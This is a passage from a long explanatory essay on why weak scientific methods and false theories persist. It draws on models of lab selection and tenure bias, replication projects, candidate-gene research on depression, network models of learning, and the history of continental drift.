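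"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) suggests that poor methods last because the labs that use them publish more. These labs therefore win more jobs and grants, and train more of the students who go on to start their own labs using their teachers' methods. Poor methods can spread through a field this way even if every scientist is honest and nobody chooses a method to get ahead.

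To check this reasoning, they simulated 100 competing labs. Each lab puts some effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, into avoiding false positives. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

false-positive rate = power / [1 + (1 − power) × effort]

chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every new positive finding and no new negative ones. After each round an older lab closes, and a new lab copies the methods of a successful one, sometimes with small random changes. With power fixed at 80 percent, these rules imply the following for labs that test only new hypotheses:

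| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In the simulations, a lab that cut its effort from 75 to 15 published two and a half times as many papers. Labs with lower effort left more successors, so average effort fell and false findings increased.

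Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made conditions unusually favorable to replication. Journals accepted every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell to its lowest level, even when half of all studies were replications. Frequent replication could make careful labs more successful than careless ones on average, but the careless labs that were lucky enough not to be caught had the best records of all, so new labs copied them.

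The model shows that this process could happen without any dishonesty, but not that it has happened. In the model, success depends almost entirely on the number of papers, but Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real hiring committees often try to judge quality. The survey of statistical power is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Power stayed low for fifty years, which shows that warnings failed, but the reason may be that many researchers misunderstood statistics, and power did not get worse.

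### Candidate genes for depression

Research on the genetics of depression shows how much work a field can build on a shared weak method. In the 1990s, geneticists could not afford to scan whole genomes, so they chose "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant and compared versions of them in people with and without depression. The most popular candidate affects how the brain handles serotonin. Early studies found promising links, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results.

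In the early 2000s, a paper offered an explanation. It reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with a short version of the serotonin gene. If so, studies that ignored stress could easily miss the gene's effect. Researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018, and many looked for similar interactions between genes and experiences.

*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes and had few robust findings. Seven of the 26 genes with meta-analyses had a significant result. One meta-analysis of the serotonin gene pooled 39 studies and found 9 percent higher odds of depression among people with one version of the gene (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 16 percent).

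The studies were far too small. Among 103 studies of interactions between genes and environments published from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people. When geneticists later scanned whole genomes, the strongest single variant they found for depression changed the odds by only about 4 percent. A study needs about 34,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. With 345 people, the chance is about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent false-positive rate. A significant result is therefore almost as likely for a gene with no effect as for one with an effect this small.

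The results from that decade fit this explanation. Researchers reported significant results for 96 percent of new interactions, but for 27 percent of attempts to replicate earlier ones. Replications that found no effect tended to have larger samples than those that found one. Genetic studies of other diseases had similar problems. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases replicated consistently, although researchers had studied each link at least three times.

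In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, after registering their main analyses in advance. For the 16 genes with a clearly favored variant, they tested that variant against up to eight measures of depression, in case proponents objected that they had measured the wrong kind. They also tested whether the variant's effect depended on childhood abuse, adult trauma or other hardships. In case proponents objected that the standard was too strict, they used a lenient threshold that corrected only for the number of variants.

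One variant had a significant effect on its own, changing a score for current symptoms by less than 2 percent. With more than 100 such tests, one result like this could easily be chance. No interaction with hardship was significant. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes were. One of the 18 genes was linked to depression in one large dataset but not in the other.

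Large studies often measure depression crudely, so the team also simulated severe measurement errors. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss, the study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for earlier studies to find. It also easily detected the effect of childhood abuse, which raised the odds of depression by about 66 percent. The test did not rely on the published studies' results, so it was an independent check on them, and its samples were large enough to expose a false positive.

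Some researchers still study interactions of this kind. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reviews studies of whether candidate genes change the link between exercise and depression, and warns that such studies have often combined modest samples with flexible analysis.

### Repeating published studies

The candidate-gene test covered one unusually weak literature. To learn how common such problems are, researchers have repeated many studies from a single field. The best-known project is the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible. Results were significant in 97 percent of the original studies and 36 percent of the replications.

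*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer biology papers but finished only 50 experiments from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that 43 percent of the replications of positive effects were significant in the same direction as the original, compared with about 87 percent expected if the original effects had been accurate. The unfinished experiments may well have been less reliable, since the team often had too little information to repeat them.

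Two more projects reported results in 2026. SCORE, a program funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, drew on papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals across the social and behavioral sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe replications of 274 claims from 164 of these papers. The median replication had 99.6 percent power to detect an effect as large as the original. Success rates were similar across disciplines, ranging from 42.5 percent of papers in economics to 63 percent in education, which had only 13 papers.

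In Brazil, 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used one of three common methods: a test on cultured cells, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative's *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) reports that an independent committee accepted 90 of the 143 completed replications as valid. Those 90 covered 45 experiments.

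| Project | Original results tested | Replications significant in the original direction | Fall in typical effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | about 50% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects | 43% | 85% |
| Social and behavioral sciences (SCORE), 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 58% |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2026 | 45 experiments | 20% | 90% |

Effects shrank substantially in all four projects, though the last column is only a rough comparison because the projects measured effects on different scales. SCORE's result falls between the 41 and 62 percent in the first example of the formula. But a replication can miss a real effect that is much smaller than the original study reported, so SCORE's result doesn't measure the share of findings that are true.

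The Brazilian project also found that replications gave weaker support to experiments whose senior author published at a higher rate, as the model of competing labs would predict. This is only a correlation among 45 experiments, and the project tested many possible predictors, but it is more direct evidence for the model than fifty years of low statistical power.

These failures can have serious consequences. Errington and colleagues cite the example of a research institute that retested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in mice. Earlier studies in the same kind of mouse had reported benefits, but the institute found none. Eight of the drugs had already failed in human trials involving thousands of patients.

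### Changed conditions and the meaning of success

Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and colleagues challenged the psychology project within months. Their *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) argued that the project contained three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with quite high reproducibility. The project's defenders answered in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and that neither was yet warranted.

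When a finding fails to replicate, its defenders often argue that conditions have changed. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment on political behavior that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes something about why the original experiment worked. The replication may fail because that assumption is wrong, even if the original finding is correct.

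The Brazilian project provides a partial test of this defense, because two or three laboratories repeated most of the experiments. Their results typically differed from the original by about 20 percent more than they differed from one another. If changed conditions were the whole explanation, the two differences should have been about the same size. This suggests that the published results were unusual, and selection for significance is a likely reason. But the laboratories' results also differed a good deal from one another, so local conditions matter too.

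The idea that the serotonin gene matters mainly under stress was also an explanation that limited an effect to certain conditions. It was reasonable and testable, but it failed in large samples. Even when such an explanation is right, it narrows the original claim. For example, a drug that works only in one laboratory's mice is of little use to patients.

The success rate also depends heavily on how researchers define success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the SCORE results and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3 percent. The highest rate comes from pooling each replication with the original study and checking whether the combined result is significant. This favors success because the original result was nearly always positive. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval. A large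 replication has a narrow interval, so an original estimate that is only moderately too high will fall outside it.

Counting a replication as successful when it finds a significant effect in the original direction is easy to understand and gives a success rate near the middle of the range, but the rate is sensitive to the replication's power. Measurements in the Brazilian replications varied much more than in the originals, so many of the replications had less power than planned. Restricting the count to the 35 experiments with adequate power raises the success rate only from 20 to 26 percent.

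Some shrinkage is normal, because any selection of positive results will include some that were lucky and will look weaker the second time. But Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. The project's decision to replicate only positive results therefore excluded few claims, and most of the selection must have happened before publication.

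The headline of a Karolinska Institutet press release, *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), is too strong, because a single failed attempt does not show that a result can't be replicated. A successful replication can also mislead if it copies a flaw in the original design. Projects that reuse original materials are good at exposing chance results and selective reporting, but may miss such flaws.

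### Preregistration and larger samples

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan for a study before they see the data, should reduce the bias term u in the formula, while larger samples raise power. Some of the best evidence that larger samples help comes from the candidate-gene team. The team also took the 16 strongest variants from a genome-wide study of depression, which had not chosen its genes in advance, and tested them in a separate sample. Three passed. The team had expected only two to seven to pass because the effects were so small, and chance alone would rarely have produced even one. But genome-wide studies also use a significance threshold a million times stricter than 0.05, so larger samples are not the only explanation for this result.

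The social sciences show less sign of improvement. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates between papers from 2009 and 2018 (p = 0.14). With 164 papers spread over ten years, they could have missed a moderate improvement, and papers published since 2018 may be more reliable.

Preregistration also works only as well as researchers can follow their plans. In the Brazilian project, outside reviewers had checked every laboratory's preregistered protocol, yet deviations were very common. Most came from the nature of the experiments or from problems with equipment and supplies. The committee rejected 18 replications for deviations alone and 12 because the laboratory had used the wrong unit of analysis. It could make these decisions without seeing the results because the laboratories had registered their plans and documented their work, whereas reviewers of an ordinary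 paper often have no plan to compare it with.

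## When like-minded experts judge each other's work

Reviewers who have no registered plan to check a paper against must rely on their own idea of good research, which they mostly learned from their teachers. The same is true of the people who decide on jobs and grants. If they slightly favor candidates from their own school of thought, they can keep a false theory alive even though each of them means to choose the best candidate.

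In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) worked out when this happens. They modeled scientists who come up for tenure, a permanent post whose holders train students and judge later candidates. The model could also apply to grants, awards or publication, because people who succeed at these often go on to judge others.

### How a small bias can protect a false theory

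The model has two theories. One is closer to the truth, but nobody knows which one. Every tenured scientist supports one of the theories and trains students who adopt it. When a student comes up for tenure, one randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether to grant it. Successful candidates then train students, and the rest leave. Nobody switches theories, so a theory spreads only if its supporters win tenure more often than their rivals.

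An unbiased evaluator judges candidates only by the quality of their research. The better theory usually leads to better research, but luck and talent matter too, so the evaluator makes mistakes. Akerlof and Michaillat use two terms from statistics to describe the evaluator's accuracy. Significance, α, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a supporter of the better theory, and power, 1 − β, is the probability of rejecting a supporter of the worse one. Power is low if the field has little evidence to tell the theories apart, or if evaluators ignore the evidence it has.

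Bias, ε, changes the chances of both mistakes. Evaluators who hold the worse theory reject supporters of the better one with probability (1 + ε)α and accept supporters of the worse one with probability (1 + ε)β. For evaluators who hold the better theory, the two probabilities are (1 − ε)α and (1 − ε)β. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, candidates have the following chances of tenure:

| Evaluator | Candidate supports the better theory | Candidate supports the worse theory |
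|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60% | 50% |
| Biased, holds the better theory | 68% | 40% |
| Biased, holds the worse theory | 52% | 60% |

Let σ be the share of tenured scientists who hold the better theory, which is also the chance that a candidate gets one of them as evaluator. The average chances of tenure are then

supporters of the better theory: 0.68σ + 0.52(1 − σ) = 0.52 + 0.16σ

supporters of the worse theory: 0.40σ + 0.60(1 − σ) = 0.60 − 0.20σ

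The two groups' success rates are equal when σ, the share of tenured scientists who hold the better theory, is 0.08/0.36, or about 22 percent. If the share is 30 percent, the better theory's supporters succeed 56.8 percent of the time and their rivals 54 percent, so the theory spreads. If the share is only 10 percent, supporters succeed 53.6 percent of the time and rivals 58 percent, so the theory dies out.

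In general, the better theory wins from any starting point if

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε)

Otherwise it loses whenever its initial share is below

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)]

In the example, power would have to be at least 57 percent to guarantee that the better theory wins, and it is only 50 percent.

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a shortage of experiments slows the removal of false theories but doesn't prevent it. In the model, he is right if evaluators are unbiased. Supporters of the better theory then always have the advantage, 60 percent against 50 in the example, and weaker evidence only narrows the gap. But enough bias, more than about 11 percent in the example, can shift the advantage to the worse theory. As the evidence gets weaker, even a tiny bias means that the better theory needs to start with close to half the field.

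This can happen even when both sides are equally biased. Akerlof and Michaillat compare their scientists to two species of flour beetle that biologists kept together in jars. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so one species always died out, and sometimes the survivor was the species that did worse when kept alone. The better theory can also lose when a committee decides on tenure, or when that theory's supporters are the more biased side or train more students.

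A field can escape a worse theory by getting better evidence and using it. In the example, if 10 percent of scientists hold the better theory, it starts to spread once power rises above about 54 percent. Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this escape with the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun. Copernicus published it in 1543 and won few converts for decades, but it spread rapidly after Galileo's telescopes, from 1609, revealed the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter.

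The size of the bias in practice is uncertain. Akerlof and Michaillat cite studies that found favoritism toward the same school of thought in hiring, peer review and grants. But *Is novel research worth doing?*, which examined peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavor more novel papers, and that editors tended to prefer them. It also notes that funding competitions tend to select against novelty. None of this measures ε directly, since a novel paper may still support the reviewer's favorite theory.

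### Bloodletting and radical mastectomy

Akerlof and Michaillat argue that in medicine, good evidence sometimes existed but had no effect on who became a doctor. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the illness with similar patients bled on days five to nine. The death rate was 76 percent higher in the first group. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients he had treated in Edinburgh without bloodletting. More than a third of pneumonia patients there had died when bloodletting was the standard treatment.

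Yet the 1909 edition of William Osler's influential medical textbook still called local bloodletting, with cups or leeches, "certainly advantageous in robust subjects." Similar advice remained in editions as late as 1942. The historian John Harley Warner, who studied nineteenth-century doctors' letters and reports, concluded that they thought treatment depended on observing the individual patient, and that they would not give up what tradition and their own experience supported "on account of somebody else's numbers."

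The numbers were weaker evidence than Akerlof and Michaillat suggest. Patients bled on day five had already survived four days of pneumonia, so the quickest deaths could only occur among the patients Louis bled early. Bennett compared his patients with those of earlier years, who may have been sicker. But the difference between no patients dying and a third dying is far too large to be chance, and should at least have prompted more tests.

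Radical mastectomy lasted for similar reasons. William Halsted introduced the operation in the United States in 1892 to treat breast cancer. It removes the breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes in the armpit, and it left many survivors badly disabled. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic in which patients who had smaller operations lived just as long. Yet in 1968, 86 percent of breast cancer operations were still radical mastectomies.

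Surgeons had some reason to doubt Crile's figures, because matched groups can differ in unrecorded ways. A randomized trial was the obvious way to check them, but leading cancer surgeons fiercely opposed one. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called letting such trials decide individual patients' treatment "scientific Russian roulette." The trial began more than ten years after Crile's article. Its results, published in 1981, showed no difference in deaths but a large difference in the survivors' condition.

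Meanwhile, trainees had qualified as breast surgeons by showing that they could perform radical mastectomies well. A trainee who doubted the operation gained nothing from being right. In the model's terms, this promotion system had close to zero power, regardless of the evidence.

### Whether new theories wait for a new generation

The model's assumption that nobody changes their mind is almost certainly too strong. If careers last 30 years and the field stays the same size, the better theory in the example without bias would need about 700 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of the field. Even if every new recruit supported it, that growth would take 66 years through retirement alone. Physicists corrected the speed of light within about fifteen years, and official bodies accepted early peanut feeding within two years of the LEAP trial, which means many experts must have changed their minds.

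Scientists who switch theories because of evidence help the field correct itself faster than in the model, but switching to fit in with the majority makes a false majority even harder to shift.

Akerlof and Michaillat took the assumption from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who quoted the physicist Max Planck. Planck wrote that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Some eminent scientists do reject a new idea until they die, as the chemist Linus Pauling did with quasicrystals, a kind of ordered solid. But his example doesn't show that a whole field has to wait for the opponents of an idea to die before accepting it.

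Studies comparing older and younger scientists have given Planck's claim little support. One study, described in Hektoen International, examined 78 scientists' written opinions from 1859 to 1869, the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and found that age did not influence whether they accepted evolution. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. In *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) suggest that the older geologists' secure jobs made it safer to accept an unorthodox view. They also cite a review that calls the evidence on Planck's claim "generally mixed."

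Scientists did come to accept both evolution and plate tectonics, however. If older scientists had completely blocked a true theory, nobody could have included it in such a study.

Sobchuk and Beheim tested the idea on more than 23,000 novels. They found that subject matter changed more because new authors arrived and old ones left than because authors changed topics. But novelists don't have to abandon a topic when the evidence goes against it, so this finding is a poor guide to science.

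Younger scientists do seem more willing to work with new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analyzed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that those by younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. Steimer, in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes an analysis published in *Science* which found that younger scientists more often replaced established ideas, while older scientists more often found new links between familiar ideas. These findings are compatible with the studies of evolution and plate tectonics, because scientists can take up a new idea without accepting that an old one was wrong.

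### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's claim more literally. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that compares the content of articles, they found the small subfield around each paper that these scientists had published as senior author in their last five years of life, 3,076 subfields in all. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

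After the death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The additional papers came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number in the top 1 percent for citations rose by 38 percent, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed.

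The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on other literature. All the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield, which suggests that the newcomers brought in assumptions the insiders did not share.

The scientists who died had seldom had formal control over who got funded or published. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were simply reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The increase after a death was about 13 percent in the subfields of the more highly cited scientists and 4 percent, which could be due to chance, in those of the others. Akerlof and Michaillat's model leaves out candidates who never apply, and they would make it even harder for a rival theory to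 grow.

Some evidence also supports biased judging. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, papers by outsiders did not increase where more of the former collaborators sat on grant panels, though this estimate is imprecise. Azoulay and colleagues also did not count ordinary manuscript reviews, which a leading scientist could have used to keep rivals out without holding any formal position.

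The study doesn't show that the subfields had been wrong. The new papers didn't usually overturn earlier findings, and the newcomers published no more in total than before, because they had moved from other topics. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure may help a young field, since shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's work. They also warn against applying the results to fields organized differently from the life sciences.

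### When sharing results ends the search too soon

Outsiders who stay away from a famous scientist's field at least keep working with other ideas. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman used a model from economics to show why such separation can help a community find the truth.

In his simplest example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but each of them gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. When all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and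 46 percent. They now all use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to 56 percent and she would have tried again. The probability of two unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so this outcome is not especially rare. A dietary guideline can cause a similar problem when it removes the variation in diet that would reveal its mistake.

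Zollman then simulated larger groups. In the sparsest network, a ring, each researcher saw only two neighbors' results, while in the densest, everyone saw all the results. Researchers in the ring were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. The pattern was similar when he tried every possible network of up to six researchers. A few bad results could discourage everyone in a dense network at once, while in a sparse one somebody usually kept testing the new treatment.

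The ring's advantage depends on the question being very hard. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. An ordinary trial with 80 percent statistical power would need nearly four million patients in each group to detect that difference. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other values. With ten researchers who each collected 1,000 results per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage was larger when researchers collected fewer results per round.

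Larger groups also had less to gain from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected network found the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time, and the ring found it every time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network. Few patients would benefit from waiting about a hundred times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

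More communication is better in other versions of the model, where researchers regularly try the treatment they think is worse, or where some members of the network are only trying to win the others over to their view. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore doubt that the benefit of sparse networks is common in real science. But some fields do work with far too little data. The typical study of genes and environments described in the last section had about 1 percent of the participants it needed, and a few misleading results could easily sway a field like that.

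Laboratory experiments give the idea some support. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) reviews several in which groups of volunteers searched for the best solution to a problem. Limiting what they could see of one another's work sometimes improved the result because they tried more varied solutions. He concludes that diversity helps with hard problems but matters little with easy ones.

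People can also mislead one another by sharing conclusions without the data behind them. Zollman describes a game in which players guess whether a bag holds more red or blue marbles. Each player privately draws three marbles and then announces a guess. Suppose the first three players say red, and you draw two blue and one red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, so blue can at best tie across your two draws, and the other announcements lead you to say red as well. So does everyone after you. But the third player would have said red whatever the draw, so that announcement gave you almost no information. In experiments, groups largely behave as the theory predicts and fail to use all the information their members have.

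Scientists could avoid this problem by publishing their data along with their conclusions. To prevent stopping too soon, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some researchers keep testing the less popular theory, which preserves variety without slowing the spread of good evidence. But the whole field benefits from this work, while the researcher who does it is worse off for probably backing the wrong theory. Zollman therefore warns that researchers left to themselves may do too little of it.

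## True claims rejected for years: continental drift and quasicrystals

Most researchers who back an unpopular theory turn out to be wrong, but experts have sometimes taken years to agree with one who was right. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists did not believe it until the late 1960s. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman found a solid with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Most crystallographers accepted the result within about five years of its publication in 1984.

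### Wegener's evidence and his mistakes

Nineteenth-century geologists explained mountains as wrinkles that formed as the Earth cooled and shrank. *Continental Drift*, by the historian Naomi Oreskes, describes how this theory collapsed in the early twentieth century. Geologists found folds in the Alps and the Appalachians that would have required an impossible amount of shrinking, and physicists discovered that radioactive rocks produce heat. Surveyors found that mountains and continents float on denser material, a principle called isostasy.

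Isostasy also undermined a popular explanation for matching fossils on distant continents. Many paleontologists supposed that similar extinct plants and animals had lived on both sides of an ocean because land had once connected the continents and later sunk. But continental rock is too light to sink to the ocean floor, so Wegener reasoned that the continents must have moved.

Alfred Wegener had been reading geology seriously for only about four months when he presented the idea of continental drift in January 1912, but he already had several kinds of evidence. The edges of South America and Africa fit together, and mountain belts that stop at the coast on one side of the Atlantic seem to continue on the other. Ancient glaciers had left deposits in South America, South Africa, India and Australia. With the continents in their present positions, ice would have had to cover most of the Southern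 Hemisphere and reach India. If the continents had formed a single landmass near the South Pole, an ice sheet no larger than those of the recent ice ages would have been enough.

Wegener also made serious mistakes. He thought Greenland had split from Europe so recently that it must still be moving away at about 2 meters a year, which is at least 100 times too fast. Early editions of his book relied on a report that continental rock melts at a higher temperature than the rock beneath it, which would let solid continents push through a softer layer. By 1929 it was clear that most continental rock melts at a lower temperature. He also suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents, but in 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Jeffreys also argued from earthquake waves that the Earth's interior was too stiff to let continents move.

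### Why American geologists were the most hostile

According to Oreskes, the usual explanation for the rejection of drift, that nobody could say what moved the continents, is false. In 1929 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and that these currents carry the continents. He also answered the argument from earthquake waves by pointing out that rock can be rigid during an earthquake and still flow under stress that lasts millions of years. Geologists now accept the main points of this account. Many of Holmes's contemporaries thought he had found the cause of drift, but Oreskes reports that the opposition did not weaken. Still, nobody could test for the currents at the time, so critics could fairly object that Holmes had described a possible mechanism without showing that it existed.

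Europeans were more receptive to continental drift than Americans, who called the theory "unscientific" (Oreskes 1999, *The Rejection of Continental Drift*). According to *What kind of revolution occurred in geology*, Wegener's early supporters came almost entirely from the Southern Hemisphere, where much of his evidence lay.

Oreskes attributes the American hostility to drift to standards that had served American geologists well. They believed that a good scientist gathers observations and weighs several explanations against them. To them, Wegener seemed to have started with one grand theory and then looked for support. American geologists also inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that the present is a reliable guide to the past, so that tropical animals meant tropical latitudes. If the continents had moved, the arrangement of land and sea could have changed the climate at any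 latitude, making such inferences unreliable.

The remaining standard came from isostasy. In John Henry Pratt's version, the crust reaches the same depth everywhere, and mountains stand high because their rock is lighter. In George Airy's, mountains have deep roots, as icebergs do. American surveyors used Pratt's version to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States so precisely that many geologists came to think it was proven. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it unevenly, as in Airy's version, so drift seemed to contradict a successful theory. But Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the success of Pratt's version did not rule out Airy's. The surveyors had assumed a uniform depth to make their predictions, and their colleagues treated that assumption as a finding.

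This account explains a good deal, but geologists outside America also objected to Wegener's method. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes the British geologist Philip Lake, who complained in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause." The Americans also did not always follow their own standard. Rollin Chamberlin, whose father had named the method of weighing several hypotheses, listed 18 objections to drift in 1926. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Fano and Macchia cite, argues that Chamberlin was mainly defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed.

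In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed another explanation for the fossils, in which narrow land bridges like the isthmus of Panama had risen between the continents from time to time and then sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, and isostasy made it hard to see how they could have sunk. American geologists widely accepted the idea anyway. When the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a much fuller collection of evidence for drift in 1937, it had little effect in North America.

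### How strong the case was in the 1930s

Fano and Macchia tried to calculate how probable drift should have seemed by about 1930. They began at 5 percent because the theory was so speculative. For each kind of evidence, they then estimated how likely it would be if continents move and how likely it would be if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities multiplies the odds on drift.

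| Evidence | Probability if continents move | Probability if they don't | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 |
| Similar fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | × 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | ÷ 9 |
| American data that fit Pratt's version of isostasy | 0.4 | 0.9 | ÷ 2.25 |

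Together these multiply the odds by 81. The starting odds were 1 to 19, so the final odds are 81 to 19, or a probability of 81 percent. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift in the 1930s.

The result depends heavily on treating the first three kinds of evidence as independent, which Fano and Macchia acknowledge is not completely true. All three required geologists to identify and date rocks correctly on distant continents, and Wegener took them from other people's publications. If they count as two independent pieces of evidence, the probability of drift falls to 32 percent. If they count as one, the evidence for and against drift cancels exactly, and the probability stays at 5 percent. The estimates also come from people who knew that drift was true. A geologist who believed in land bridges might have put the chance of similar fossils on fixed continents at 0.5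 instead of 0.1, which alone would lower the final probability from 81 to 46 percent.

So it was reasonable not to accept drift in the 1930s. The theory would also have been hard to test. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, quotes other scholars who think it remained controversial partly because the available techniques could not test it rigorously. Wegener had hoped that surveyors would measure Greenland's movement directly. Greenland actually moved less than half a meter between his first paper and his death in 1930, far too little to detect at the time.

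Dismissing continental drift as bad science was much less reasonable. A theory can be worth researching long before there is enough evidence to believe it, and Fano and Macchia's weaker conclusion, that drift was worth pursuing, holds even if drift had only a 5 percent chance of being true. Accepting land bridges was harder to defend, since American geologists required less evidence for them than they demanded of Wegener.

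### Magnetism, the sea floor and earthquakes

Geophysicists reopened the question in the 1950s while studying the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field and usually keep that direction. The field is roughly horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, so the tilt of a rock's magnetism gives the latitude where it formed:

tan(tilt) = 2 × tan(latitude)

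The tilt of a lava's magnetism shows the latitude at which it cooled. A tilt of 49 degrees, for example, corresponds to a latitude of about 30 degrees. British groups led by P. M. S. Blackett and S. K. Runcorn found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. At first this seemed to mean that the poles had wandered while the continents stayed in place. If so, rocks of the same age should point to the same pole wherever they come from. But Runcorn's group found that European and North American rocks gave consistently different paths for the pole. The difference disappeared if the two continents had once been joined. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that this result persuaded Runcorn that the continents had drifted, but that most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to appreciate it.

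The sea floor provided a more convincing test. In the early 1960s the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and moves outward on both sides. Other researchers had shown that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, combined the two ideas. If both were right, the sea floor should have stripes parallel to the ridges, magnetized in alternating directions, with the same pattern on both sides. The widths of the stripes should also match the lengths of time between reversals. The field has pointed in its present direction for about 780,000 years, so where each side moves 2 centimeters a year, the central stripe should be about 31 kilometers wide.

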